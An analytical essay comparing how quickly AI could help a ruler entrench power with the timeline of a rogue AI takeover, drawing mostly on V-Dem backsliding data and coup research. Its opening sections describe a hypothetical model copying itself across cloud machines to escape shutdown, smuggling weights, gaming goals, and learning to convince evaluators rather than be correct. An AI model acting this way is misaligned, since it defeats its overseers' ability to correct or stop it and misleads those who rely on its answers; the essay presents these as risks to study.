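# How fast AI could help an authoritarian consolidate power, compared with the timeline for rogue AI

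## What is being timed, and what counts as the end

People could use artificial intelligence (AI) to seize a government, or to make sure that nobody can vote them out of one. AI systems could also take power themselves, in pursuit of aims that nobody meant them to have. Governments, companies and charities have limited time and money for preventing either danger, so it matters which is closer. People who compare the two often misunderstand each other because "closer" can mean several things.

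### The two dangers

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on how companies use their own models before releasing them, describes a hypothetical case in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their AI company's next system. Nobody checks on them, and some of the group start using the system to gather power for themselves. The term *AI-enabled coup* refers to a coup like this, which needs only a handful of conspirators because AI does work that once took many supporters.

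In a rogue AI scenario, the same company has no plotters. Staff give a new model wide access to cloud computers so that it can run experiments overnight. Training has left the model with an aim that nobody intended. It copies itself to machines elsewhere, and by the time anyone notices, nobody can shut down all the copies. The access matters a great deal. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that a system with cloud access has opportunities that a customer service chatbot lacks, such as creating new computing resources or smuggling out the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model).

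The executive's plot is *misuse*, in which people do harm with AI that does what they want. The second story begins with *misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. Misalignment can be mundane. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent trained to collect a coin in a game where the coin always sat in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing them that an answer was correct, but no better at producing correct answers.

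A *rogue AI* is a misaligned system that acts outside human control. An *AI takeover* is the further step in which misaligned systems gain lasting power over human institutions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the usual reason to expect a takeover, which is that systems whose goals conflict with human interests may prefer a world they fully control, and so may disempower the people trying to control them.

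The border is less clear than these definitions suggest. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) sort AI risks by who or what bears the main responsibility. They class the concentration of power as a "systemic" risk, meaning harm that emerges as AI becomes part of larger social and political systems, rather than as misuse or misalignment. Yet a president who orders an AI system to spy on judges is plainly misusing it, and Grey and Segerie expect most real cases to mix causes. Solving misalignment would not remove the danger from humans either. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that a perfectly aligned system strong enough to dominate humanity would give that power to whoever controlled it.

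### Date, duration and probability

Someone who calls one danger "closer" than another may mean that it could begin sooner, that it would take less time from start to finish, or that it is more likely to happen.

The faster of two processes is often not the one that starts first or the one that is more likely. A house fire could start tonight and would take an hour, but most houses never have one. Dry rot in a damp house is close to certain and started years ago, but it takes decades.

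Power grabs by people don't depend on AI, since leaders were dismantling democracies long before it existed. An AI-enabled power grab can't start until AI systems can replace enough human supporters. A rogue AI takeover can't start until systems are capable of escaping control, and the time until then has no bearing on how long the escape would take once it began.

Probability is the quantity most easily mistaken for a forecast of timing. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits p(doom), slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, into three probabilities. Transformative AI arrives with probability p₁. If it arrives, it takes over with probability p₂, though the paper allows that a takeover could be benign. If it takes over, its goals conflict with humanity's with probability p₃. If each were one half, to take an illustrative value, the product would be one in eight. That figure doesn't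 show whether the danger falls in the next five years or the next two hundred.

A *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. A ruler who faces a steady 5 percent hazard of losing office each year has about a 60 percent chance of still being in office after ten years, because 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.60. Real hazards are rarely steady. The hazard of an AI takeover would be practically zero until capable systems existed, and could then rise quickly.

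### The stages of authoritarian consolidation

A would-be autocrat first needs office or force. Some win an election, while others attempt a *coup*, in which people inside the state illegally try to remove the sitting leader. A sitting leader can attempt a *self-coup*, a rapid, illegal power grab against the institutions that limit the office.

The next stage is weakening the checks on power, such as the courts, the legislature, the press and the opposition. Political scientists call this *democratic backsliding* when it happens in a country that began as a democracy. *Autocratization* is a broader term that also covers an autocracy becoming harsher. Backsliding that goes far enough leads to *democratic breakdown*, the point at which the country stops counting as a democracy. Often it becomes an *electoral autocracy*, which still holds multiparty elections, but not free and fair ones. The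 last stage is *entrenchment*, when ordinary political means can no longer remove the ruler. *Authoritarian consolidation* is the whole process from the first attack on the checks to entrenchment.

Hungary shows why the last two stages need separate names. Viktor Orbán came to power in 2010, and Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, class the country as an electoral autocracy from 2018, so breakdown took eight years. But voters removed Orbán in April 2026, and Chatham House's *Hungary election* (2026) put the winning party's share of the seats at nearly 70 percent. Axios' *Earthquake in Hungary* (2026), which reported the defeat, called him one of the Western world's "most entrenched" populist leaders, but in the strict sense he was never entrenched. Chatham House left open whether the system he built will survive him.

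The stages can also happen at nearly the same time. On 11 September 1973 the Chilean military overthrew President Salvador Allende and ended 46 years of democratic rule. The use of force, the end of checks on power and the breakdown of democracy came more or less together.

### The stages of an AI takeover

For an AI takeover to happen, a system must be capable enough, have a misaligned goal, get an opportunity to act on it, and then gain lasting control. Bengio and colleagues break opportunity down into how critical the surrounding systems are (such as a power grid or a bank), which channels the AI can reach, and which actions it is permitted to take.

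A takeover requires capability, a misaligned aim and opportunity at the same time, but these can arise in any order. A weak system might have a misaligned aim for years and do little about it, while a capable one might be in a setting where it can't affect anything important. The start of a takeover could therefore be the day the aim forms, the day the last missing condition is met, or the day the system first acts against its operators, and those days might be years apart. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the Chilean coup as its historical analogy for a sudden takeover, with few warning signs and little time to respond. The analogy fits the final seizure of power but leaves out the time spent conspiring beforehand.

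The end is no easier to define. Most of the literature uses the term "loss of control", which is broader than takeover, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found published definitions too varied to yield a common one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires "no clear path to regaining control". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible, and treats only the impossible ones as permanent. That permanence is called *lock-in*, a state so stable that nobody can later change it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) argues instead that control can be lost gradually, through drift and dependency, in which case no single day marks the end.

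Entrenchment is a weaker condition than lock-in. An entrenched dictator can still face an invasion or a revolution, and will eventually die. Comparing an entrenched ruler with an AI system that nobody can ever remove therefore means comparing two different degrees of permanence.

### How the choice of clock changes the answer

Two invented cases illustrate the problem. A president spends six years weakening the checks on presidential power, seizes the remaining institutions in one night, and needs ten more years to become impossible to remove. An AI system has a misaligned aim for two years before it gets a chance to act on it. It then takes control in a week, and from then on nobody can remove it.

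| Clock starts | Clock stops | President | AI system | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attack on checks, or first misaligned aim | Control of the state | 6 years | 2 years | AI system |
| Decisive move | Control of the state | 1 night | 1 week | President |
| Decisive move | Ordinary means cannot remove the winner | 10 years | 1 week | AI system |

Every row covers the same events, but the ranking reverses depending on the row. Comparing the president's six years with the AI system's one week uses a different measure of time for each.

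### How V-Dem turns judgements into a score

There is a large body of evidence with dates attached, at least for the human danger. Much of it comes from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg. Its best-known product is the *Liberal Democracy Index*, a yearly score from 0 to 1 for the quality of a country's elections, rights and checks on the executive.

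As V-Dem explains, anyone can look up whether a legislature has the legal right to investigate the executive, but judging how far it actually does so takes someone who knows the country. V-Dem therefore aims for at least five experts on each question for each country and year. *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) normally requires at least three of the five to be nationals or permanent residents of the country, and it disqualifies candidates with close ties to a political party or senior officials.

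One expert's "3 out of 4" may be another's "2". To correct for this, V-Dem uses a statistical model that estimates how reliable each expert is and how strictly each one reads the scale. The model can do this because experts also rate invented test cases, and because some 600 of them have rated more than one country. Experts also state how confident they are in each rating. The model then produces a best estimate with a range of uncertainty.

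The project then combines the answers. An electoral score, E, covers elected officials, clean elections, suffrage, freedom of association and freedom of expression. Half of E is a weighted average of those five parts and half is their product, so a collapse in one part drags down the rest. (Universal suffrage is worth little if the opposition can't stand.) A liberal score, L, averages equality before the law and individual liberty, judicial constraints on the executive, and legislative constraints. The index is

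0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E^1.585 × L

V-Dem's researchers chose the odd exponent so that a country with E at 0.5 and L at 1 would score exactly 0.5. A country with 0.8 on both has an index of about 0.66. If a leader then weakens the courts and the legislature so much that L halves to 0.4, while elections and the press stay as they were, the index drops to about 0.42.

### How an episode gets its dates

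An *episode* is a continuous period of substantial change in a country's level of democracy, with a dated start and end. The dates come from a dataset that Maerz, Edgell and colleagues built in *Episodes of regime transformation*. An episode of autocratization begins when a country's democracy score falls by at least 0.01 in one year, and it counts only if the total fall reaches 0.10. It stops if the score goes five years without further change, rises by 0.03 or more in a single year, or rises by 0.10 over five years. The end date is the last year before the stop in which the score fell by at least 0.01.

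A country that loses 0.02 a year will take five years to show up as an episode. The coding rules then backdate the start to the first year, so counts for recent years are always provisional.

These rules use the electoral score E, not the Liberal Democracy Index, so the leader in the example above, who gutted the courts and the legislature but left E unchanged, would not have started an episode. How late an episode's recorded start is depends on what a ruler attacks first. A smaller problem is that the charts published by Nord and colleagues give the start as the year before the first fall. They show Hungary's as 2009, when Orbán had not yet taken office.

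The end of an episode can also mislead, because it doesn't always mean recovery. Nord and colleagues list the episodes in Russia and Türkiye as finished because autocracy there had become stable. Maerz and colleagues record a democratic breakdown as soon as a country falls from democracy to closed autocracy, which has no multiparty elections. If it falls only to electoral autocracy, they record a breakdown once it has also held an election that is not free and fair or stayed in that class for five years.

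Yearly scores are also poorly suited to timing sudden changes. Coppedge and colleagues average each year's values, weighting them by the number of days they applied. A coup on 11 September leaves 112 days of the year, so even if every rating collapsed that day, less than a third of the fall would appear in that year's score and the rest in the next.

Türkiye shows how much the measured length of a democratic collapse depends on the chosen start date. Maerz and colleagues cite evidence that the governing party began intimidating journalists as soon as it won power in 2002, but under their own rules the episode starts in 2007. The crackdown on the Gezi Park protests, which made the trend hard to miss, came in 2013, and democracy broke down in 2014. Measured from these three dates, the collapse took twelve years, seven years and one year respectively.

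## How quickly elected leaders dismantle democratic checks

Türkiye alone can't show what pace is normal. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025. Of these, 28 were democracies when the process began, and democracy has since broken down in 15 of those 28.

That is 54 percent, and Nord and colleagues conclude that a democracy that starts to autocratize is more likely to break down than to survive. The true share could be higher, because V-Dem identified eight of the 13 surviving cases only in the last two years, and those democracies may still break down. It could also be lower, because the list covers only ongoing episodes and so leaves out countries that halted their decline, as South Korea did after its president's failed attempt at martial law in 2024.

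New democracies have fared worse. In 20 of the 44 countries, the decline came within a few years after a period of democratization. Fourteen of those 20 were democracies at some point during the rise and decline, and only four still are.

### From the first decline to breakdown

Hungary took nine years to become an electoral autocracy (2009 to 2018), counting from the year before its score first fell. In that time Orbán's government gradually removed the checks on the executive, interfered with elections and severely restricted the press. Serbia (2009 to 2014) and Mexico (2019 to 2024) each took five years. In Mexico, the governing party won the presidency and control of the legislature, then made judges stand for election.

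A baseline doesn't always match when the leader people blame came to power. Aleksandar Vučić's party entered Serbia's government only in 2012, and counting from then, breakdown took about two years. Andrés Manuel López Obrador became president of Mexico in December 2018, so the Mexican case lasted slightly longer than the baseline suggests.

India belongs with these countries. Nord and colleagues list it as an electoral autocracy in their country table and call it an autocracy in other passages, so their one statement that it has been an electoral *democracy* since 2017 is almost certainly a slip. If the year is right, India became an electoral autocracy nine years after its 2008 baseline.

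### Average speeds and what they hide

Dividing a country's total fall in the Liberal Democracy Index by the years since the baseline gives its average rate of decline. Hungary lost 0.451 points in the 16 years to 2025, or about 0.028 a year. The table shows the rates for five other countries, calculated the same way from the declines that Nord and colleagues report.

| Country | Baseline | Became an autocracy | Decline by 2025 | Years | Average per year |
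|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2008 | 2017 | 0.309 | 17 | 0.018 |
| Serbia | 2009 | 2014 | 0.313 | 16 | 0.020 |
| Hungary | 2009 | 2018 | 0.451 | 16 | 0.028 |
| Mexico | 2019 | 2024 | 0.207 | 6 | 0.035 |
| Slovakia | 2022 | still a democracy | 0.187 | 3 | 0.062 |
| United States | 2023 | still a democracy | 0.218 | 2 | 0.109 |

On these figures the United States has declined almost four times as fast as Hungary and six times as fast as India, but these long averages exaggerate the difference because Hungary and India declined faster at first. According to Nord and colleagues, Orbán took a little over four years to cause a decline as large as the American one. If it took four and a half years, Hungary lost about 0.048 a year in that period and about 0.020 a year afterwards. The American decline has therefore been a little over twice as fast as Hungary's in its early years. Serbia's decline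 also slowed. It took eight years to lose as much as the United States has lost, and lost less than half that amount in the next eight.

Some of this slowing is expected. A ruler who has captured the courts can't capture them again, and Hungary's score had much less room to fall after dropping from about 0.77 in 2009 to 0.32 by 2025.

The other difficulty is that most of these episodes haven't ended. Slovakia has been declining for three years, but nobody knows whether its episode will last four years or fifteen. Suppose ten democracies begin to backslide in 2020, and five break down after four years and the other five after twelve. A researcher who checks in 2025 and averages the finished cases will get four years, when the true average is eight.

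The usual remedy is to estimate a hazard rate, which also counts the years that unfinished cases have already survived. In the invented example, the five quick countries contribute 20 years and the five slow ones contribute 25 so far. Five breakdowns in 45 years is a hazard of about 11 percent a year. If that hazard were constant, the average time to breakdown would be nine years, which is much closer to the truth than the quick countries' average of four.

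Real datasets have the same problem. *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2022) studied 69 finished episodes that began in democracies and left out 12 still running at the end of 2021. The omission mattered little for studying the order of events, but anyone who used the 69 episodes to estimate how long backsliding takes would probably underestimate it.

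A list of *ongoing* episodes has a different bias. It overrepresents slow declines among old cases and fast ones among recent cases. Slow episodes stay on the list longer, which is why it includes India after 17 years, but it misses slow declines that began recently. Croatia's baseline is 2012, yet V-Dem identified its episode only with the 2025 data, because the small yearly losses took that long to add up. A democracy that began an equally slow decline in 2023 won't be on the list yet, whereas the United States, which has the same baseline year, already is.

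### El Salvador, 2019 to 2021

Nayib Bukele became president of El Salvador in June 2019. According to Nord and colleagues, the fall in the country's score over the next two years has almost no parallel outside military coups.

President Nayib Bukele of El Salvador began with little support in the legislature. In February 2020 he entered the chamber with armed soldiers to press deputies to approve a security loan, but he gained control of the legislature only after his party won two thirds of the seats (56 of 84) in the February 2021 election. On 1 May, the day the new legislature first met, it dismissed the attorney general and all five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. In September the replacement judges ruled that a president could run for immediate re-election, despite the constitutional ban. Bukele won a second term in 2024, and in 2025 the legislature abolished presidential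 term limits.

Bukele captured the highest court 23 months after taking office. He spent most of that time waiting for a legislative majority, and once he had it, the dismissals took one sitting. A leader could have moved much sooner with a majority from the start, or might never have captured the court without one.

El Salvador's index has fallen by a total of 0.375, to 0.09 in 2025. V-Dem still classifies the country as an electoral autocracy because it holds multiparty elections, but Nord and colleagues describe it as one of the most oppressive electoral autocracies.

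### The United States in 2025

President Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 with a majority in Congress. The American index had slipped from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.75 in 2024. In 2025 it fell 24 percent to 0.57, and the V-Dem Institute moved the country from 20th to 51st in its world ranking. During Trump's first term, the index fell from 0.85 to 0.73 over four years.

Congress's power to constrain the president fell the most. V-Dem's score for legislative constraints dropped from 0.86 to 0.61 in one year, its lowest level in over a century. One of its components is a rating from 0 to 4 of how likely the legislature or another oversight body is to question or investigate illegal or unethical acts by the executive. That rating fell from 3.2 in 2023 to 1.4 in 2025.

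Congress kept its constitutional powers to check the president but mostly stopped using them. Nord and colleagues report that the administration cancelled or redirected spending that Congress had approved, and that the Senate often failed to act as a check on appointments. Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, most of them minor. Trump also fired inspectors general, the officials who audit the government from within, at at least 17 agencies. The decline was probably so fast in large part because a legislature can stop supervising a president at once, whereas filling courts with loyal judges takes years and a new constitution usually needs a large majority.

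Judicial constraints weakened less, with V-Dem's score falling only from 0.90 to 0.84. Opponents filed more than 600 lawsuits against the administration. Four federal judges ruled against orders that punished law firms for representing Trump's opponents, and the Supreme Court ruled against the president's tariffs early in 2026. Trump responded by imposing a new 10 percent global tariff under a different law, so a defeat in court did not always change the policy. The score for freedom of expression fell further than the score for judicial constraints, from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73 in 2025.

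Since 2000, only six one-year drops in a country's score have been larger. Five followed military coups: Fiji in 2000, Thailand in 2006 and 2014, Myanmar in 2021 and Burkina Faso in 2022. The sixth, Tunisia's in 2022, followed a self-coup. El Salvador isn't among them because its losses were spread over more than one year. Nord and colleagues find only 35 larger one-year drops in V-Dem's data since 1789.

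The American decline is comparable to a coup only in its speed. Myanmar's index was 0.01 in 2025. The American score is 0.57, the same as in Greece and Slovakia, and V-Dem still classes the United States as an electoral democracy. Hungary's score was about the same four or five years after its baseline, and V-Dem continued to class Hungary as a democracy for several more years.

Elections are the main reason the American score didn't fall further. V-Dem's experts rate the conduct of elections only in years with a national election, so the 2025 index still uses their ratings of the 2024 vote, which Nord and colleagues describe as free and fair. Staffan Lindberg, who led the report team, called the 2026 midterms "a critical test" in the V-Dem Institute's announcement. Americans voted in November 2026, but V-Dem publishes each year's scores the following year (the 2025 scores came out in March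 2026), so the index won't reflect any change in the quality of elections until the 2026 scores appear.

The electoral system was under pressure well before the midterms. In March 2025 Trump signed an order that required proof of citizenship for voter registration and restricted postal voting, but courts blocked many of its provisions. The Department of Justice asked nearly every state for election records and voter lists, and sued the 24 that refused. Nord and colleagues also cite a finding that 40 percent of the country's election officials had left their jobs since the 2020 election. This evidence shows attempts to gain federal control over a process that the constitution leaves largely to the states, and that state governments and judges resisted some of those attempts. It does not show that the midterms were unfair.

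### The order in which checks fall

If leaders always attacked institutions in the same order, an observer could tell how far a country's democracy had eroded by checking which institutions were still intact. The political scientist Juan Linz described a typical sequence in 1978. As Sato and colleagues summarise it, anti-democratic movements and the government's response to them first damage civil liberties and the press. The executive then gains power at the expense of the legislature and the courts, and competitive elections are the last to disappear.

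Sato and colleagues tested this on their 69 episodes, which date from 1900 to 2021. They sorted 31 of V-Dem's indicators into three groups: seven on state institutions such as the legislature and the courts, 13 on the media and civil society, and 11 on elections and parties. They then compared the indicators two at a time.

Suppose a country's rating for independent courts goes 4, 2, 1, 1, 0, while its rating for fair elections goes 4, 4, 3, 2, 0. Elections rate higher than courts at three of the five steps, which is more than half, so the method treats elections as the later of the two to fall. Each indicator's score is the number of indicators that fell later minus the number that fell earlier, so a high score means an early decline. Consecutive years with the same ratings count as one step, so the method ignores how long each step took.

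On average, state institutions declined first, then the media and civil society, and finally elections and parties. This order matches the end of Linz's sequence but not the beginning. Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues (2025) found the same order in *How Autocratization Unfolds*, a revised version with 63 episodes up to 2022.

This order is only a tendency. The 2022 study found that in countries with long experience of democracy, the press, universities and civil society tended to decline earlier in the sequence than in newer democracies, perhaps because the courts and the legislature were harder to weaken. Since 1994, the media and civil society have tended to decline later in the sequence than they did before.

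The method may also fail to distinguish a fall from a low starting point. If a country's courts rated 2 throughout and its elections rated 4, the courts would count as falling first, although they never fell. Some of the apparent order may therefore reflect which institutions were weak to begin with. The comparison also assumes that a 3 for court independence means the same as a 3 for press freedom.

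Nord and colleagues differ on the first step, describing freedom of expression as often "the first 'domino' to fall". They find that government censorship of the media has worsened in 32 of the 44 autocratizing countries, more countries than for any other indicator. Repression of civil society has worsened in 30. These counts measure how common each tactic is, not when it began, so they don't settle the disagreement. Researchers agree more that the formal right to vote and multiparty competition tend to survive until late. In a commentary printed with Nord and colleagues' report, four of V-Dem's principal investigators point out that the average quality of elections has barely changed over the past decade in countries that still hold them, even as freedom of expression and association declined.

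One reason may be that voters notice some attacks on democracy more easily than others. *Conceptual Framework*, an online outline of a theory about how voters recognise autocratization, argues that stacking a constitutional court or changing the rules on media ownership can erode democracy while being hard for the average voter to see. Cancelling an election is obvious. A leader who still depends on votes would therefore have good reason to start with the courts and leave elections alone for as long as possible.

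The independence of the authority that runs elections doesn't fit this pattern. In the 2022 study, it declined early in the episodes that ended in breakdown, as did the legislature's oversight of the executive and its willingness to investigate. All three declined later, relative to other indicators, where democracy survived. Democracy survived in only seven of the 69 episodes, which is too few to support much of a prediction about the United States, where both legislative indicators have fallen steeply. The 2025 version stresses that the sequence is remarkably similar whether or not democracy survives, and doesn't list these warning signs among its main findings.

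### Whether the experts exaggerate

All of these speeds depend on expert ratings. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng objected that the evidence for a worldwide decline in democracy rests mostly on such judgements. They looked instead at things an outsider can count, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, leaders evade term limits, and journalists are attacked. These indicators showed little sign of a global decline over the previous decade.

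Little and Meng considered two explanations. Experts might have become stricter after years of alarming news about democracy, and so given lower ratings for the same conduct. Or leaders might have switched to subtler methods that experts notice but that don't show up in counts of events. Little and Meng thought the first explanation was simpler, but they did not rule out the second.

Carl Henrik Knutsen and other V-Dem researchers replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that the supposedly objective indicators cover only part of what democracy means and often involve judgement themselves. They also tested whether V-Dem's experts had become harsher in their ratings over time, and found little evidence that they had. The second explanation also fits what political scientists believe about recent autocrats. If leaders choose the steps that voters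 are least likely to notice, simple counts will tend to miss those steps too.

V-Dem's researchers disagree about how to present the data. The four principal investigators who wrote the commentary stand behind the ratings but criticise Nord and colleagues for "inflated language" and too little attention to uncertainty. They note that the average country's index fell only from 0.374 to 0.372 between 2024 and 2025, and that 175 of 179 countries showed no statistically significant change. They also consider the start and end dates of episodes to be in many respects arbitrary, which makes any estimate of duration less reliable.

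The dispute matters most for the slow cases. India has lost about 0.018 a year, and a gradual tightening of standards could account for a good part of a trend that small. Tighter standards could hardly explain the United States' fall of 0.18 in a year when the world average barely moved, but a bias confined to its raters could explain some of it. About three quarters of V-Dem's experts hold a doctorate, and universities are among the administration's targets, so some of the American raters may have personal reasons to be harsh.

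However, many of the events in the fast cases don't depend on anyone's rating. Salvadoran legislators removed five judges on a known date, and Trump dismissed inspectors general at 17 or more agencies. The experts decide how far such events should lower a country's score. If they had lowered the United States' score by half as much in 2025, it would still have fallen by 0.09 in a year, almost twice Hungary's average annual decline in its early years under Orbán.

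## How quickly coups and self-coups succeed or fail

Officers who seize a capital, or a president who sends troops into parliament, often know by the next morning whether they have won, while elected leaders who dismantle checks on their power one at a time usually need years. That speed depends more on how soldiers and officials decide whom to obey than on how fast troops can move.

### Why the outcome comes within hours

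The standard account comes from the political scientist Naunihal Singh, whose book *Seizing Power* (2014) draws on interviews with people involved in Ghana's many coups. *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (Anderson 2016) lists the three theories that Singh compares. In the first, a coup is like a battle, which the stronger force wins. In the second, it is like an election, in which officers back the side whose politics they prefer. In the third, it is a coordination game, in which each officer mainly wants to end up on the same side as the others.

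Singh argues that coups are coordination games. According to the War on the Rocks review of his book, people in a coup tend to choose the side they expect to win. Few officers want to fire on their own army, and those who back the loser may go to prison or be shot.

Suppose an army has ten battalions and the plotters command one. The other nine commanders all prefer the government, but each will join the coup if they believe at least four battalions already have. If they know the true number, none of them join and the coup collapses. If a broadcast convinces them that five battalions have joined, all nine join, and the coup then has more battalions than the broadcast claimed. The same army, with the same preferences, can therefore end up on either side depending on what its commanders believe.

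This is why plotters head for television stations. In an interview for On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook*, Singh said that plotters should take over the main channels, shut down the rest and announce that they have already succeeded. The announcement is usually premature, but commanders who believe it back the plotters, which puts them in charge. Parliament buildings have no tactical value, but they matter for the same reason, because holding one makes the plotters look like they are winning.

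Plotters can also influence the commanders directly. Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled coups at the research organisation Forethought, described one of the book's examples on the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. The plotters call the top officers to a meeting, declare that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait. If nobody objects, each officer concludes that the others support it. Davidson argues that a tenth of an army could win this way even if two thirds of it backed the government, provided those two thirds didn't know how many they were.

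A bluff of this kind doesn't last long. The longer it goes on, the more time commanders have to telephone one another and the government has to show that it still exists. In Spain in February 1981, civil guards stormed the lower house of parliament in the early evening. About seven hours later, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in military uniform to oppose the coup. Singh credits the broadcast with defeating it.

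The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* objects to Singh's theory because several coups failed even though the plotters controlled national broadcasting, as in Turkey in July 2016. Singh argues that the Turkish plotters used the station badly. They made a newscaster read an anonymous statement instead of putting a general on camera, which would have signalled confidence, and they left CNN Türk on air long enough for President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan to use it. This explanation is plausible, but if every failed coup counts as a failure to persuade, no coup could disprove the theory.

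Success rates by rank are a better test of Singh's account against the battle theory. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021) found in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* that officers who belonged to the political elite succeeded in 76.4 percent of the coup attempts they led, while officers outside it succeeded in 29 percent. The gap fits Singh's account, because insiders can summon the other commanders to a meeting, but it fits the battle theory just as well, because insiders also command more troops. Capozza notes in *When Coups Win*, a theoretical model of coups, that the actors with the least firepower succeed most often, which the battle theory can't easily explain.

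### What slows or stops a seizure

A coup takes hours, but preparing for it takes much longer, and plotters spend most of that time finding people they can trust. Each recruit makes the coup more likely to succeed but also more likely to leak. If every recruit independently had a 3 percent chance of informing the government, a plot with 20 recruits would have about a 54 percent chance of staying secret, and a plot with 50 recruits would have about a 22 percent chance.

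Many plots end at this stage. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a registry at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 coup events between 1945 and early 2026. In 281 of them, nearly a quarter, the plotters never got beyond conspiracy. The true share must be higher, since the registry can't include plots that were never discovered. A leak can also spoil a coup without preventing it. The Turkish plotters had planned to move at three in the morning, when most people would be asleep. An officer informed the intelligence service the afternoon before, so they moved that evening, while the streets were full.

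Once a coup begins, it depends on people carrying out plainly illegal orders, which may include shooting fellow citizens. An officer can stop it without rebelling. Driving slowly, asking for written confirmation or failing to pass on an order delays the plotters, who have little time to spare. Singh notes that strong plotters tend to take power quickly and almost silently, and that violence usually means persuasion has failed.

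Rulers can add to the delay by dividing their forces. *The Rush To Personalize* (Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin) describes how Muammar Gaddafi did this in Libya after surviving coup attempts in 1975 and 1980. He brought members of his own tribe into sensitive posts, armed "revolutionary committees", and set up several overlapping paramilitary units, including a brigade under one of his sons. A plotter who had won over the regular army would still have had to win over or defeat these other forces. After another attempt in 1993, Gaddafi relied on only one of the paramilitary units for protection.

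Civilians can also refuse to cooperate after the plotters have taken power. Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back because it faced so much opposition across society. Soldiers can occupy a ministry overnight, but they still need other people to run it. All these obstacles arise because plotters need human help, so AI systems that could replace the helpers would matter a great deal.

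### How often coups succeed

Albrecht and colleagues compared their dataset, CAM, with those of Powell and Thyne, Marshall and Marshall, the Cline Center, Singh, and De Bruin. The percentages below are calculated from the counts they report.

| Dataset | Years | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM (Albrecht and colleagues) | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | 48% |
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2017 | 475 | 235 | 49% |
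| Marshall and Marshall | 1950–2017 | 530 | 210 | 40% |
| Cline Center, military coups | 1946–2005 | 511 | 227 | 44% |
| Singh | 1950–2000 | 471 | 238 | 51% |
| De Bruin | 1950–2017 | 409 | 207 | 51% |

The first two datasets list different events, although they look almost identical. Albrecht and colleagues dropped 34 of Powell and Thyne's events and added 37 others. Powell and Thyne count any open, illegal attempt by soldiers or powerful civilians inside the state to remove the leader. Albrecht and colleagues count only attempts by military officers, and removed mutinies in which soldiers rebelled against their superiors without trying to take over the government.

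The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. The Cline Center's current registry lists 472 realized coups and 408 failed attempts, a success rate of 54 percent. Counting the 281 conspiracies as failures lowers the rate to 41 percent.

Researchers also have to decide how long plotters must hold power before a coup counts as successful. Powell and Thyne require seven days. Singh requires the old government to be out for at least a week and the new one to be substantively different. Albrecht and colleagues require ten days, because the period just after a coup is often uncertain. These rules classify coups rather than measure how long they last, and the success rates in the table don't show whether a typical coup took three hours or three days.

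Capozza argues that the success rate of coups, about one half, mostly reflects how much risk plotters will accept, rather than coups being a toss-up. Plotters choose when to act, and they wait until their chances seem good enough to justify the risk of execution. If Capozza is right, anything that made coups easier would lead to more attempts, but the share that succeeded might hardly change.

### Power grabs by sitting leaders

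A president who attempts a self-coup has a large advantage over a colonel who attempts a coup, because officials and soldiers already obey the president and expect others to keep obeying. The president's opponents must change those expectations quickly.

Political scientists John Chin and Joe Wright, who helped create the Colpus dataset, wrote in Asia Times that more than four in five self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945 had succeeded. Only about half of ordinary coup attempts did. Nearly three quarters of ordinary attempts took place in dictatorships, according to Timoneda and colleagues. Most self-coups that failed did so because military and party elites deserted the leader, sometimes after mass protests had made soldiers nervous.

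The self-coup figure is based on 46 attempts, so it implies no more than nine failures. It also leaves out leaders who sounded out their generals, got a discouraging answer and dropped the idea. Such caution is likely because leaders who fail rarely stay in power for long. Chin and Wright found only one who stayed in office for more than a year after a failed attempt, Joaquín Balaguer of the Dominican Republic, and he had to accept early elections in which he could not stand.

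Other researchers use different definitions and arrive at very different totals.

| Source | Years | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldsmith | 1950–2022 | Sudden, illegal power grabs by sitting leaders | 147 |
| Chin and Wright, in Asia Times | 1945–2024 | Self-coup attempts by elected leaders | 46 |
| Zhu | 1945–2023 | Leaders' attempts to stay beyond their original term | 83 |
| Baturo and Tolstrup | 1918–2019 | Expansions of power by sitting leaders | 495 events, 279 leaders |

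In *Power Grabs from the Top*, Goldsmith (2024) combined eight existing datasets with original research and found large discrepancies between the datasets. Another count, from early 2021, lists 148 self-coup attempts since 1946, 110 in autocracies and 38 in democracies. The total is almost the same as Goldsmith's, but the two counts cover different periods and may not include the same cases. The 38 attempts in democracies are broadly consistent with Chin and Wright's 46, since their count runs almost four years longer and includes later cases such as Tunisia and South Korea.

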